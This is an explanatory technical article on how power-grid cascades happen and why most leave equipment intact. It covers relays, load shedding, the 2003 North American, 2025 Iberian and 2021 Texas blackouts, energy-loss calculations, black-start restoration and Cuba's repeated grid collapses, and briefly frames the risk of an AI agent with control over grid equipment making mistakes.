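# Irreversible physical damage and long recovery times in infrastructure cascades

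## What makes an infrastructure failure reversible

An infrastructure cascade is a chain of failures in which each failed component overloads or disconnects the next. The best-known are large blackouts. Gas, water and heating networks depend on electric pumps, compressors and controls, so a grid failure can spread to them, though they can also fail on their own. Some cascades end within hours or days because the machinery survives and operators only have to restart and reconnect it, while others wreck machines that take months or years to replace.

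The initial size of an outage is a poor guide to how long it will last. On 14 August 2003, a cascade cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, states that 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand was lost and that parts of the United States waited up to four days for power. The failure of a single transformer may cut off one district, or nobody, and still leave the grid without that transformer for more than two years.

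### How a grid stays in step

Most power stations make electricity by spinning a heavy magnet, the rotor, inside coils of wire. The rotor's speed sets the frequency of the alternating voltage, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. All the rotors on one alternating-current grid turn in step, even when they are a thousand kilometres apart. Engineers call this synchronism. If a generator falls out of step, large surges of power flow back and forth between it and the others, and even a modest loss of synchronism can damage the generator.

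Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronic converters that shape their output to match the grid's wave, rather than through a rotor locked to the grid in this way. Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* that replacing spinning generators with converters at first lowers the grid's inertia, the stored motion that slows any change in frequency. The frequency of a low-inertia grid therefore falls faster after a sudden loss of supply.

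Grids store little energy compared with what they deliver, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When demand exceeds generation, the generators' rotors make up the difference from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the grid's frequency drops. When generation exceeds demand, the rotors speed up. Small changes in frequency are normal, but large ones cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades.

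Voltage must also stay within limits. Voltage that is too low damages motors and can collapse across a whole area, while voltage that is too high breaks through insulation and causes electric arcs. Lines and transformers have heat limits as well, because current warms them, and a hot overhead line stretches and sags toward whatever is underneath. The first high-voltage lines to fail in Ohio on the day of the 2003 blackout had touched untrimmed trees.

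Transformers change the voltage between one part of the grid and another. Generators produce electricity at roughly 10,000 to 25,000 volts, and transformers raise it to several hundred thousand for long-distance lines. This reduces losses because power equals voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. For the same power, raising the voltage twentyfold cuts the current to a twentieth and the lost heat to a four-hundredth. Other transformers bring the voltage back down near customers. The transformers that link power plants to high-voltage lines are large power transformers, usually rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. Each MVA of capacity can deliver at most one megawatt of power.

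Power in this network divides among all the available paths according to their electrical resistance and related properties, so operators cannot direct it along a chosen route. When one line goes out of service, the power it carried shifts immediately to the remaining lines, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

### Relays, circuit breakers and the control room

A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt the current of a short circuit. A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a limit. This automatic disconnection is called a trip. Relays act in fractions of a second to take a line, transformer or generator out of service before it is damaged.

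Each time this protection trips a generator, it prevents damage to that machine but leaves the others without its output. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described setting generator protection as balancing the individual machine against the grid and its customers, with settings tight enough to prevent damage but loose enough to keep the generator connected for as long as possible. Other relays disconnect customers instead, in what engineers call load shedding. When the frequency falls too far, they cut off blocks of demand so that the remaining generators can keep up.

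Human operators act more slowly. From a control room, they watch measurements from hundreds of sites and send remote commands to open or close breakers, raise or lower generators' output, and adjust voltages. Gas and water operators do the same with valves, compressors and pumps. North American grid operators must always keep the grid able to survive the loss of its single most important line or generator. After such a loss, they have at most half an hour to restore that margin.

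The rule works only if the operators know the state of the grid. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, the northern Ohio utility where the trouble began. Judging by the operators' logs, one of them knew of the failure by 14:14 and a colleague at another desk learned of it at 15:45, 20 minutes before the cascade started, though they may have written the entries later.

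The failure then spread because relays cannot always distinguish a short circuit from an overloaded line. A short circuit causes high current and low voltage, and so does the extra load a line takes on when neighbouring lines disconnect. Relays tripped healthy lines, which pushed more power onto others. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Most had no fault of their own and disconnected because of conditions on the grid. The Task Force concluded that human operators cannot stop a cascade of this sort once it is under way.

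So a cascade can be very large and still consist mostly of equipment protecting itself. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, treats cascading blackouts and equipment damage as separate dangers, and a grid can suffer either one without the other. NERC's definition of operating reliability, which PS-Wiki's *Operating Reliability* reproduces, is the ability to withstand sudden disturbances while avoiding both uncontrolled cascading blackouts and damage to equipment.

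### Three kinds of failure

What has to happen before service can return depends on what the failure left behind.

| Kind of failure | State of the system | What ends it | Usual timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible outage | Machinery and controls intact | Restarting and reconnecting | Hours to a few days |
| Control-system loss | Machinery intact, but the computers that monitor and command it are out of action | Restoring, reprogramming or replacing the computers | Days to months |
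| Equipment loss | Machinery broken | Repair or replacement | Months to years for large machines |

A reversible outage can still be hard to end. Most power stations need electricity from outside to run their own pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. If the whole grid is down, operators need a black start, which means restarting it without outside power. They begin with the few generators that can start unaided and extend the live network from there, keeping generation and demand in balance at every step. This takes hours and can go wrong, but operators don't have to wait for replacement equipment to be manufactured.

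For a control-system loss, the timescale in the table is the time to restore the computers, which may differ a good deal from how long customers go without service. If staff can go to the sites and work the breakers, valves and pumps by hand, service can return long before the control system does. Until the control system is back, the company needs more people, has less information and reacts more slowly, so a second fault is harder to handle. Repair time depends largely on what the failure damaged. Reloading software from a good backup is quick compared with replacing small computers at hundreds of remote sites.

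Equipment can be lost when stress comes too fast for the relays, when protection is missing or wrongly set, or when the damage comes from something no relay measures. Recovery then depends on whether a spare exists. Without one, the owner must wait out the lead time, which is the time from order to delivery, and then install and test the replacement.

A failure can change from one of these kinds to another during an event. A plant that loses outside power is at first in a reversible outage, with its equipment intact. Batteries then run down and the emergency generators use up their fuel. If the outage outlasts the plant's coping time, which is how long it can go without outside power before damage begins, it becomes equipment loss. A single event can also include more than one kind of failure, as when most customers get power back within a day but a few must wait for repairs to a damaged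 substation.

### Measuring the total loss

To compare a short, huge outage with a long, small one, both have to be on the same scale. For electricity the natural measure is unserved energy, the electricity customers would have used during an outage but did not receive. Let P_unserved(t) be the power that customers are missing at time t. Plotted over time, it forms the outage curve, and the total loss is the area under it:

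E = ∫ P_unserved(t) dt

With power in gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) and time in hours, E comes out in gigawatt-hours (GWh).

*Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events* (Dobson, 2023) shows that, for a typical event, this area equals the amount lost multiplied by the average time to restore it. Cutting the amount lost by 10% therefore reduces the area as much as cutting the average restoration time by 10%. Duration matters more in practice because restoration can take anywhere from minutes to years, while the size of an outage cannot exceed total demand.

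Utility records show the effect even in ordinary storms, which differ far less than that. Pandey, Kandaperumal and colleagues (2025), in *Resiliency metrics quantifying emergency response in a distribution system*, calculated the same kind of area for nine storms, using customers instead of gigawatts. One storm interrupted service to about 128,000 customers, for a total of 283,000 customer-hours. Another interrupted service to only 89,000 but totaled 753,000 customer-hours, more than two and a half times the harm by this measure, because the average interruption lasted about eight and a half hours instead of a little over two.

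Restoration times also have a long tail that averages don't show. Dobson fitted a curve to North American events from 2015 to 2021 in which at least ten elements of the high-voltage grid failed together. In a typical event, half of the failed elements are back about five hours after the first one returns. Measured from the same point, his parameters imply an average restoration time of about 17 hours, and nearly three days until 95% are back, because a few slow repairs account for much of the total outage time.

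Equipment loss stretches that tail much further. Suppose a grid loses 25 GW at once and restores it evenly over 16 hours. The outage curve is a triangle, and its area is

½ × 25 GW × 16 h = 200 GWh.

These figures are close to those for Spain in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, which the trade publication Digital Substation gives as 25,638 MW and 16 hours. The assumption of even restoration is not critical, because the total would only double if every customer waited the full 16 hours.

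Now suppose that damaged equipment leaves a steady shortfall of 0.5 GW for 128 weeks. The curve is a long, low rectangle:

0.5 GW × 128 weeks × 168 h per week ≈ 10,750 GWh.

*Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, reports that the average US lead time for a power transformer was 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. Waits for high-capacity units have since reached up to four years, according to pv magazine USA (2026). The shortfall is a fiftieth of the size of the blackout, but over 128 weeks its total is about 54 times as large. Its total passes that of the blackout after 400 hours, or just under 17 days.

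The second figure is an upper bound, because real grids reroute power. Other lines and transformers take over part of the load, other generators raise their output, and the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single element is meant to keep one broken machine from cutting anyone off. Missing capacity becomes unserved energy only in the hours when demand exceeds what the remaining equipment can supply, which may be a few hot afternoons or cold evenings a year. The true total could be zero, but rerouting would have to cover nearly all of the shortfall to close the gap between the two examples. If it covered 98%, the remaining 10 MW would still add up to about 215 GWh over the 128 weeks, slightly more than the energy lost in the whole blackout.

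Unserved energy is a crude measure of harm because it gives a gigawatt-hour missing from a hospital the same weight as one missing from a shopping centre, and the first hour without heating the same weight as the fiftieth. It is still good enough to show why the condition of the machinery matters so much when a person or a system sends a wrong command.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. Operational control is the authority to issue commands that change the state of physical equipment, as a control-room operator does with breakers, valves and generators. If an agent with operational control makes a mistake, which of these failures could it cause, and how long would each last?

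## Why most grid cascades leave equipment intact

A grid cascade usually begins with the loss of a line, transformer or generator, which disturbs current, voltage or frequency elsewhere in the grid. Relays then trip one component after another, usually before they can overheat, overspeed or break down. A whole region may therefore lose power even though nearly all its equipment could run again.

Relays can protect equipment from the overloads in a typical cascade because metal and insulation take minutes to heat up enough to be damaged, while a relay and its breaker need only a fraction of a second to act. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, one Ohio line ran at 160 to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. Some other stresses cause damage faster than any relay can act.

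### What the relays protect

Each type of relay guards against a different way of breaking equipment.

| Protection | What the relay measures | Damage it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Overcurrent | Current above a limit | Overheated windings, sagging or melted conductors |
| Distance | Ratio of voltage to current on a line | Burning from a short circuit that keeps drawing current |
| Overvoltage | Voltage above a limit | Broken-down insulation, overheated transformer cores |
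| Undervoltage | Voltage below a limit | Stalled and overheated motors, including a power plant's own pumps |
| Overfrequency and overspeed | Frequency or shaft speed above a limit | Rotors and blades torn apart by their own rotation |
| Underfrequency | Frequency below a limit | Turbine blades cracked by vibration |
| Differential | Mismatch between current entering and leaving a machine | Fire and further burning after insulation fails inside |

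Unlike other types of protection, differential protection operates only after something has broken. In a healthy transformer, the current going in matches the current coming out, after allowing for the change of voltage. A mismatch means current is escaping through failed insulation. Tripping the transformer at that point reduces the repairs needed but does not prevent them.

Distance relays did the most to spread the 2003 blackout. They disconnect a line when the ratio of voltage to current falls too low, and that ratio falls under heavy load as well as in a short circuit. If voltage sags to 80% of normal while current doubles, the ratio falls to 40% of normal, which may be low enough to disconnect a healthy line.

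Load shedding, which is meant to stop the spread before generators trip, has to be automatic because frequency can fall so quickly. If the spinning machines on a grid hold kinetic energy E, and demand exceeds generation by ΔP, the frequency f changes at a rate of

df/dt = −f ΔP / (2E).

If E equals four seconds' worth of demand and a 60-hertz grid suddenly loses a tenth of its supply, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 0.1 ÷ 8, or 0.75 hertz per second, until other generators respond. Around Detroit in 2003, it fell at about 2 hertz per second.

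Underfrequency relays shed load in steps, with the last step just before generators would disconnect to protect their turbines. Undervoltage load shedding similarly supports local voltage. Northern Ohio had no undervoltage scheme in 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron early enough might have prevented the entire blackout.

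### North America, 14 August 2003

The cascade began at 16:05:57, when Sammis-Star, a 345,000-volt line into northern Ohio, tripped without a short circuit. A backup distance relay, meant to detect faults on more distant lines, had responded to heavy load and low voltage. For the next three minutes, the grid settled after each loss. At 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, two more lines tripped and cut northern Ohio's supply from the south and west. Power flowing from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW, and over the next 80 seconds power plants in the area lost about 940 MW of output.

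From 16:10:36, lines failed within fractions of a second of one another. Several tripped across Michigan, and at 16:10:38.6 the last 345,000-volt line linking Cleveland to the east tripped too. Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland could now draw outside power only through Ontario. A power surge flowed around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and reached 3,700 MW at the Michigan border. Relays on the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York reacted to it as they would to a fault. By 16:10:45 most of the Northeast, along with Ontario and eastern Michigan, had split from the rest of the eastern grid.

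The separated area had too little generation for its demand and soon broke into smaller islands, sections of grid running on their own. Load shedding across the affected region disconnected more than 25,000 MW of demand, but voltage and frequency were swinging too violently for this to rebalance most of the islands. Eastern New York shed 7,115 MW and still collapsed. Ontario blacked out at 16:11:58, losing 22,500 MW. Most of New England survived because its generation and demand happened to be nearly equal. An island in western New York also survived, still serving about 5,700 MW, and became the starting point for restoration.

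Most generators tripped late in the cascade. The Task Force counted 29 that tripped before the surge around Lake Erie, 50 in the seven seconds when the Northeast broke away, and 431 after the islands had formed. Its account of the cascade includes a transformer fault at one Michigan power plant, but no destroyed generator. *Frequently Asked Questions About the Loss of the Electric Power Grid* (2003), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the day after the blackout, reports that the affected reactors shut down automatically to protect equipment and that all the plants functioned as designed.

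### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

High voltage drove the Iberian blackout, so it was a different kind of cascade from the one in 2003. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the Iberian blackout the first of its kind in Europe.

The mechanism depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth every cycle in an alternating-current grid to build up the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines, without doing work for customers. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power.

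Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Whenever a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power and the voltage around it rose. That could trip another plant, which raised the voltage further.

Power on the European grid oscillated from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports to France and switching lines back in. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose, though it stayed within its permitted range. At 12:32 it started climbing quickly, as large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Small losses on local networks came before the larger trips. Jones (2025), in *Report reveals timeline of Iberia blackout catastrophe*, describes the cause of these small losses as unknown at the time.

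| Time | Event | MW | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units lost (208 MW); net demand on local networks up by about 317 MW | 525 | 525 |
| 12:32:57 | Transformer serving renewable plants near Granada trips on overvoltage | 355 | 880 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 | 1,607 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 | 2,535 |

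At 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had tripped. ENTSO-E (2025) reported early in its investigation that the frequency had fallen to 48.0 hertz, against a normal 50. The last link, a direct-current line to France, stopped at 12:33:24. Spain and Portugal had both lost their entire load, which in Portugal was 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation.

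Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It corrects a shortage of generation, and here the generators were disconnecting because of high voltage. It may have made matters worse, since disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute, warns of this effect. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review and have an interest in who is blamed, but the effect follows from the physics.

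More spinning mass, which adds inertia, would not have prevented the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, describes simulations in which Spain and Portugal still fell out of step even with higher inertia. A larger reserve of equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain already had some equipment of this kind, called shunt reactors, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand.

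Neither ENTSO-E's briefing nor Power Magazine's summary mentions any broken equipment, though neither rules it out. Voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for only 16 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), a blog post that reprints a section of the final report. Spain's high-voltage grid was fully back by about 04:00 the next morning, which would have been hard with many large transformers or generators out of action. An earlier separation of the peninsula from the rest of Europe, in July 2021, caused no major damage to the power system, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from the EU's energy regulators.

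### Texas, 15 February 2021

The Texas grid has only small links to its neighbours, so it can import little in an emergency. During the severe cold of February 2021, equipment froze at power plants and gas facilities while demand for heating was very high. Early on 15 February, generators were failing faster than operators could disconnect customers. The frequency dropped to about 59.3 hertz and stayed below 59.4 for 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

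A fall in frequency of around 1% is harmless to most equipment, but it can damage the long blades in steam turbines. Each blade has natural frequencies at which it vibrates strongly, and designers keep these away from the turbine's normal running speed. If the turbine slows, the blades may start to resonate. A few seconds of this does little harm, but metal fatigue accumulates and remains after the speed recovers. Generator relays therefore trip the machine after a limited time at low frequency.

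Texas used up about half of that time. If the frequency had stayed low for about that long again, generators in working order would have begun to disconnect. Each trip would have deepened the shortage and lowered the frequency further, probably causing a total blackout. Operators prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off more customers, with about 20,000 MW disconnected at the worst point of the emergency. Many of those customers waited days for power because the cold had left the grid short of working plants and fuel.

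### When equipment does break

Relays can only disconnect equipment, so they cannot stop a tower from falling. In December 1982, high winds on the US West Coast brought down a tower on a 500,000-volt line, and the tower fell into the line next to it. Three more towers then failed on each line, and the falling wires brought down two smaller lines underneath. More than five million people lost power in the blackout that followed, but the physical damage came from the wind and the falling towers and wires. Overloading can also cause lasting damage before any relay trips, since a hot conductor may melt or sag into a tree and burn.

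Protection can also be missing or fail to operate. A breaker may stick or a relay may lose battery power, and a short circuit then continues until protection further away isolates a larger area. Another danger is out-of-phase closing, the connection of a generator or grid section while its voltage wave is out of step with the grid's, which can wrench a generator's shaft. In the 2003 cascade, a line in Michigan tripped and then reconnected automatically while the voltage waves at its two ends were 70 degrees apart, where a full cycle is 360. The line had no relay to check for this, but the Task Force found no evidence that nearby generators were harmed.

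A turbine can break even when its relays have worked correctly. A large one takes many minutes to coast to a stop, and its shaft must float on a film of oil the whole time. The pumps that supply the oil normally run on the plant's own electricity, which a blackout may cut off. Backup pumps run on batteries. If those fail too, the shaft rubs against its bearings, melts their soft lining and may be scored or bent. The turbine could then be out of service for months, even if the grid recovers by evening.

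### Protecting machines or keeping the lights on

A relay set too loose can leave a generator's owner paying for a cracked turbine, while one set too tight can contribute to a blackout, whose harm falls mostly on customers. An owner left to choose therefore has good reason to set the relay to disconnect early.

In 2003, some generators tripped in conditions that did not threaten them. Others disconnected before load shedding could work, which left their islands with even less power. The Task Force also criticized the relays on the lines. After the Sammis-Star line tripped, another 13 important lines tripped on backup distance protection in under five minutes. The Task Force estimated that without those trips, overloaded lines might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into an object below. Operators could have used that time to disconnect some customers deliberately,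 though the wires would have run hotter and some might have been damaged.

ENTSO-E's panel similarly found that many protection settings at generating facilities in Iberia departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. When the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on its high-voltage side was 417.9 kilovolts, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the panel's investigation. That was within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts. The relay was measuring voltage on the other side, where it can be too high even when the main grid's is not.

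The number of disconnections that came too early is less certain. According to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), owners of several plants told the panel they had no fault records, so it could not identify the cause of some of the trips. The Task Force had the same problem in 2003, when it received no useful information about why 40% of the generators that went offline during or after the cascade had done so.

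There is also a dispute over who should have prevented the high voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent incorrect disconnections. EPRI sees repeated overvoltage trips as a symptom of poor voltage control across the whole system, which is partly the grid operator's job. The panel's findings support both complaints. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, at or just below the level at which generators were allowed to disconnect, so even a correctly set relay had little or no margin.

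The panel recommended that Spain keep to the narrower European voltage range and that grid operators check generators' protection settings. Delaying a trip does little harm to a machine if the overvoltage is small and brief. At higher voltages insulation can fail almost at once, so the permitted delay has to shorten as the voltage rises, and no setting can fully protect both the machine and the grid.

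## Restarting a grid from total shutdown

After a cascade shuts down a whole grid, nearly every power station may be undamaged but unable to start. A coal-fired plant has to pump water into its boiler, blow air into the furnace, grind coal and push oil through its bearings before it can generate electricity. The pumps, fans and mills that do this typically use 5 to 10% of the plant's rated output, so a 500 MW unit needs 25 to 50 MW, which normally comes from the grid.

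Hydroelectric plants are the easiest to start without outside power, because the water is already behind the dam and a battery or small diesel generator can open the gates and supply the current that magnetises the rotor. Some gas turbines can also start themselves, using a diesel engine or battery-powered motor to spin the shaft until combustion keeps it turning. A battery can begin a restart only if it has a grid-forming converter, which creates its own voltage wave. Most batteries have converters that follow an existing wave, which a dead grid does not have. Global Transmission, a trade publication, also uses the term "black-start unit" for plants that can separate from a failing grid and keep running.

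### From one unit to a whole grid

Operators first open breakers across the dead network so that voltage reaches only the parts they choose. They then start the first unit and energise a route, called a cranking path, from it to a larger plant. Power from the first unit runs the larger plant's pumps and fans.

The early danger on this path is high voltage, because a line that carries almost no load supplies reactive power. If nothing is connected at the far end of a line of length l, and losses are ignored, the voltages at its two ends are related by

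V_far / V_near = 1 / cos(360° × l / λ),

where λ is the wavelength, about 6,000 km at 50 hertz. For a 300 km line the angle is 18 degrees and the far end is about 5% above the near end. The generator makes this worse. A 400-kilovolt line of that length supplies more than 150 megavolt-amperes of reactive power. A small hydro plant cannot absorb so much, and its own voltage climbs too. Operators therefore prefer short paths, run the generator below its normal voltage and connect shunt reactors.

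A large transformer draws a brief, distorted surge of current when it is switched on. If the small network restored so far resonates at one of the frequencies in that surge, the voltage can build up until equipment trips. A study of battery restarts published by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes a case in which resonance in the early network grows without limit.

Operators have to reconnect some customers early, because large plants cannot run steadily at very low output. AEMO (2025), the Australian grid operator, advises that load must rise in step with generation. Operators therefore often reconnect customers whose location and demand suit the restart before those who need power most.

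Each block of load slows the generators, and a small island has little stored motion to resist the change. Take a 150 MW hydro plant whose rotors hold three seconds' worth of its full output, or 450 MW-seconds. By the frequency formula given earlier, a 10 MW block makes its frequency fall at

50 × 10 / (2 × 450) ≈ 0.56 hertz per second.

On a 25,000 MW grid with the same proportion of stored energy, the rate would be about 0.003 hertz per second. The hydro plant also responds slowly because the water in its pipes takes a few seconds to speed up. Operators must keep the first blocks small and let the frequency settle after each one.

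A block may also draw more power when it is reconnected than it did before the blackout. Thermostats normally switch fridges, water heaters and air conditioners on at different times, but after hours without power, they all run at once. If 40% of a district's usual demand comes from appliances that run a third of the time, that part triples, and the district draws 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 times its usual demand. Rooftop solar restarts only once the voltage is steady, so a district with panels at first draws even more from the grid. Minutes later, when the panels restart, the district may send power into an island too small to use it.

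Several islands usually grow at the same time. To join two of them, operators match their voltages and frequencies, wait until the voltage waves line up and close a breaker between them. A relay should block the breaker from closing if the mismatch is too large, since out-of-phase closing can damage generators. Joining small islands may take several attempts because their voltage and frequency shift with every new block of load. The operators also have to agree which plant will control the frequency of the combined island, or the controls of two plants may counteract each other.

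While an island is small, it may depend on one or two generators and have little in reserve. If the largest generator trips, load shedding may not restore the balance quickly enough to prevent another blackout. The operators then have to start again with less charge in their batteries.

AEMC (2025), the body that makes Australia's electricity market rules, divides the process into three stages: stable islands, then the remaining lines and power plants, then the remaining customers. Neither Australia's existing restart standard nor the draft replacement set a target for the last stage, according to AEMO, so a grid can meet its official restart target while many homes are still without power.

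### What runs out in the meantime

The breakers and relays in a substation run on batteries during a blackout. Owners often size these for about eight hours, though some last much longer. Once the batteries are flat, operators can no longer switch the substation remotely, and a crew has to bring a generator. Telephone exchanges and mobile masts have their own batteries, many of which last only a few hours. Once those run out, a control room may be unable to reach the power plants and local network companies it needs to coordinate.

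Fuel supplies also run down. Diesel generators empty their tanks, and filling stations cannot pump more without electricity. Gas-fired plants depend on pipeline pressure, which falls if electric compressors stop.

Thermal plants, which make electricity from heat, cool down while they are off. A steam plant that gets outside power within a few hours is still hot and can restart quickly. Once it has cooled, operators must warm the thick steel of the boiler and turbine slowly, because uneven expansion can crack it, and the start may take most of a day. Early delays in getting power to these plants therefore slow the grid's restart further.

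### Spain and Portugal, 28 and 29 April 2025

High voltage caused the Iberian blackout, which left Spain and Portugal without power at 12:33. According to ESIG's slides from the investigation, Spain began its restart with power from France and Morocco and added black-start plants later, while Portugal began with two black-start plants and later got help from Spain.

Most of the times below come from the Spanish government's report on the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) gives the first and last times, Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) gives the number of islands and the times when the two grids were fully restored, and EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025) gives the Portuguese starts.

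| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:43 | France energises a substation at Hernani, in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Morocco begins to supply southern Spain |
| 13:07 | First customers return, 31 MW near the French border |
| 13:35 | France energises a substation in Catalonia |
| About 14:34 | Southern island restarts after losing the Moroccan supply |
| 15:14 | First thermal unit connects |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
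| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants start, after two failed attempts |
| 17:49 | Duero and Basque islands join |
| 18:36 | Spain sends voltage to Portugal |
| 19:53 | Basque and Catalan islands join |
| 00:22 | Portugal's high-voltage grid is fully back |
| About 04:00 | Spain's high-voltage grid is fully back |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

Many of Spain's attempts to build islands from local plants failed. According to Power Magazine's summary of the final report, attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to energise all these areas from neighbouring ones. Some black-start units were hard to start. Elsewhere, wind and solar output that operators could not control destabilised the islands. Voice communications failed at local network companies and power plants, though the national grid operators'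 systems kept working.

Help from neighbouring countries limited the effect of these failures. France had a live line into Spain ten minutes after the collapse, and the lines from France later carried up to about 1,500 MW, according to EPRI. Portugal borders only Spain, which had also lost power, so it waited six hours for outside voltage. It still finished restoring power before Spain, having lost less than a quarter as much demand.

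Recovery sped up as the grid grew. Spain connected its first thermal unit at 15:14 and had 13 running by 21:20, roughly one every half hour. It connected another 18 by 03:09, or about one every 20 minutes. The Spanish government's report gives two times for the return of half the demand, 22:30 and about an hour later. Even using the earlier time, and assuming constant demand, Spain's unserved energy comes to about 250 GWh, a quarter more than the 200 GWh that a steady 16-hour recovery would give.

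EPRI reports that 62% of Spain's high-voltage substations had power again after nine and a half hours. The other 38% had by then been without power for longer than an eight-hour backup battery lasts.

### Cuba's repeated collapses

Castillo (2026), in *Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Power Outage as Energy System Crumbles*, counted the total shutdown of Cuba's grid on 14 July 2026 as the fifth of the year and the tenth in about two years. The previous one was eight days earlier, on 6 July. Jimenez (2026) reported in *Massive Blackout* that the state power company found no fault in the thermal units running at the time. Nearly 24 hours later, most of the island was still dark, according to Vasquez (2026) in *Cuba Faces Prolonged Blackout Nearly 24 Hours After National Grid Collapse*.

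On 18 September, two 220-kilovolt lines failed one after the other and Cuba's whole grid went down again. Morales (2026), in *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026*, described a slow and partial recovery the next day. Counts of the year's blackouts differ, and CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) called this one "at least" the sixth. On 25 October, a line trip cut off two eastern provinces, Santiago de Cuba and Guantánamo. The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026) reported that the country was already short more than 1,700 MW.

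Cuba has no power line to another country, so every restart has to begin with its own plants. Its shortage of generation matters even more, because a restart can only return a grid to its condition before the collapse. Spain had enough working generation to meet demand once operators had reconnected it. Cuba's restored grid still cannot supply all its customers and has almost no reserve, so the loss of one line or generator can bring it down again. Each outage may be reversible, but reconnecting the grid does not fix the lack of fuel and working plants that makes the next collapse likely.

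### How reliably black-start units start

Data on restarting a grid from total shutdown is limited because few grids need it. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts major power outages at one or two a year worldwide, and not all of those are total shutdowns.

After the Iberian blackout, black-start attempts failed in at least five of the seven zones in Spain's restoration plan, according to the final report. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also mentions black-start units that failed to start. These reports are not enough to calculate a failure rate for the units themselves, because an attempt can also fail when a line trips or the new island collapses. The Spanish government's earlier report even lists Galicia and Asturias-Cantabria among the areas where hydro plants formed islands, so some attempts probably worked for a time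 or in part of a zone.

Having several black-start units helps less than their individual reliability suggests, because their failures may not be independent. If n units each start with probability p, independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Three units that each start 70% of the time would then all fail in fewer than 3% of blackouts. The true figure is higher if the units rely on the same fuel supplier or on a telephone network that the blackout has disabled.

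Tests that resemble a real blackout could show which units work. ENTSO-E's panel recommends making realistic tests of black start and island operation mandatory every three years. According to Digital Substation, the recommendation also covers units whose voltage regulators or protection have changed significantly. The panel also recommends joint exercises at least every three years, clear rules for reconnecting solar plants, and 24 hours of backup for voice links that do not rely on public networks.

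In the United States, *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires grid operators to verify their restoration plans at least every five years, but lets them use simulation or analysis of real events instead of testing. A simulation can check whether a generator could absorb the reactive power from a cranking path, but it will not detect a flat starter battery. *Quick insights*, from the Australian network company AusNet, describes a fuller test in which a black-start unit energises part of the real high-voltage network. Such tests are hard to arrange because operators must first take those lines out of normal service. Staff also know in advance when the test will happen.

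### How long a restart takes

A national grid can restart in roughly half a day to a day if little or nothing is damaged. Portugal took just under 12 hours. Spain took about 15 and a half hours to energise its last substation and three more hours to meet nearly all its demand. Heise online reports that people regarded this as a masterstroke for an outage of that size. Restarting is likely to take longer for grids without strong neighbouring grids or enough generation, as Cuba's experience suggests.

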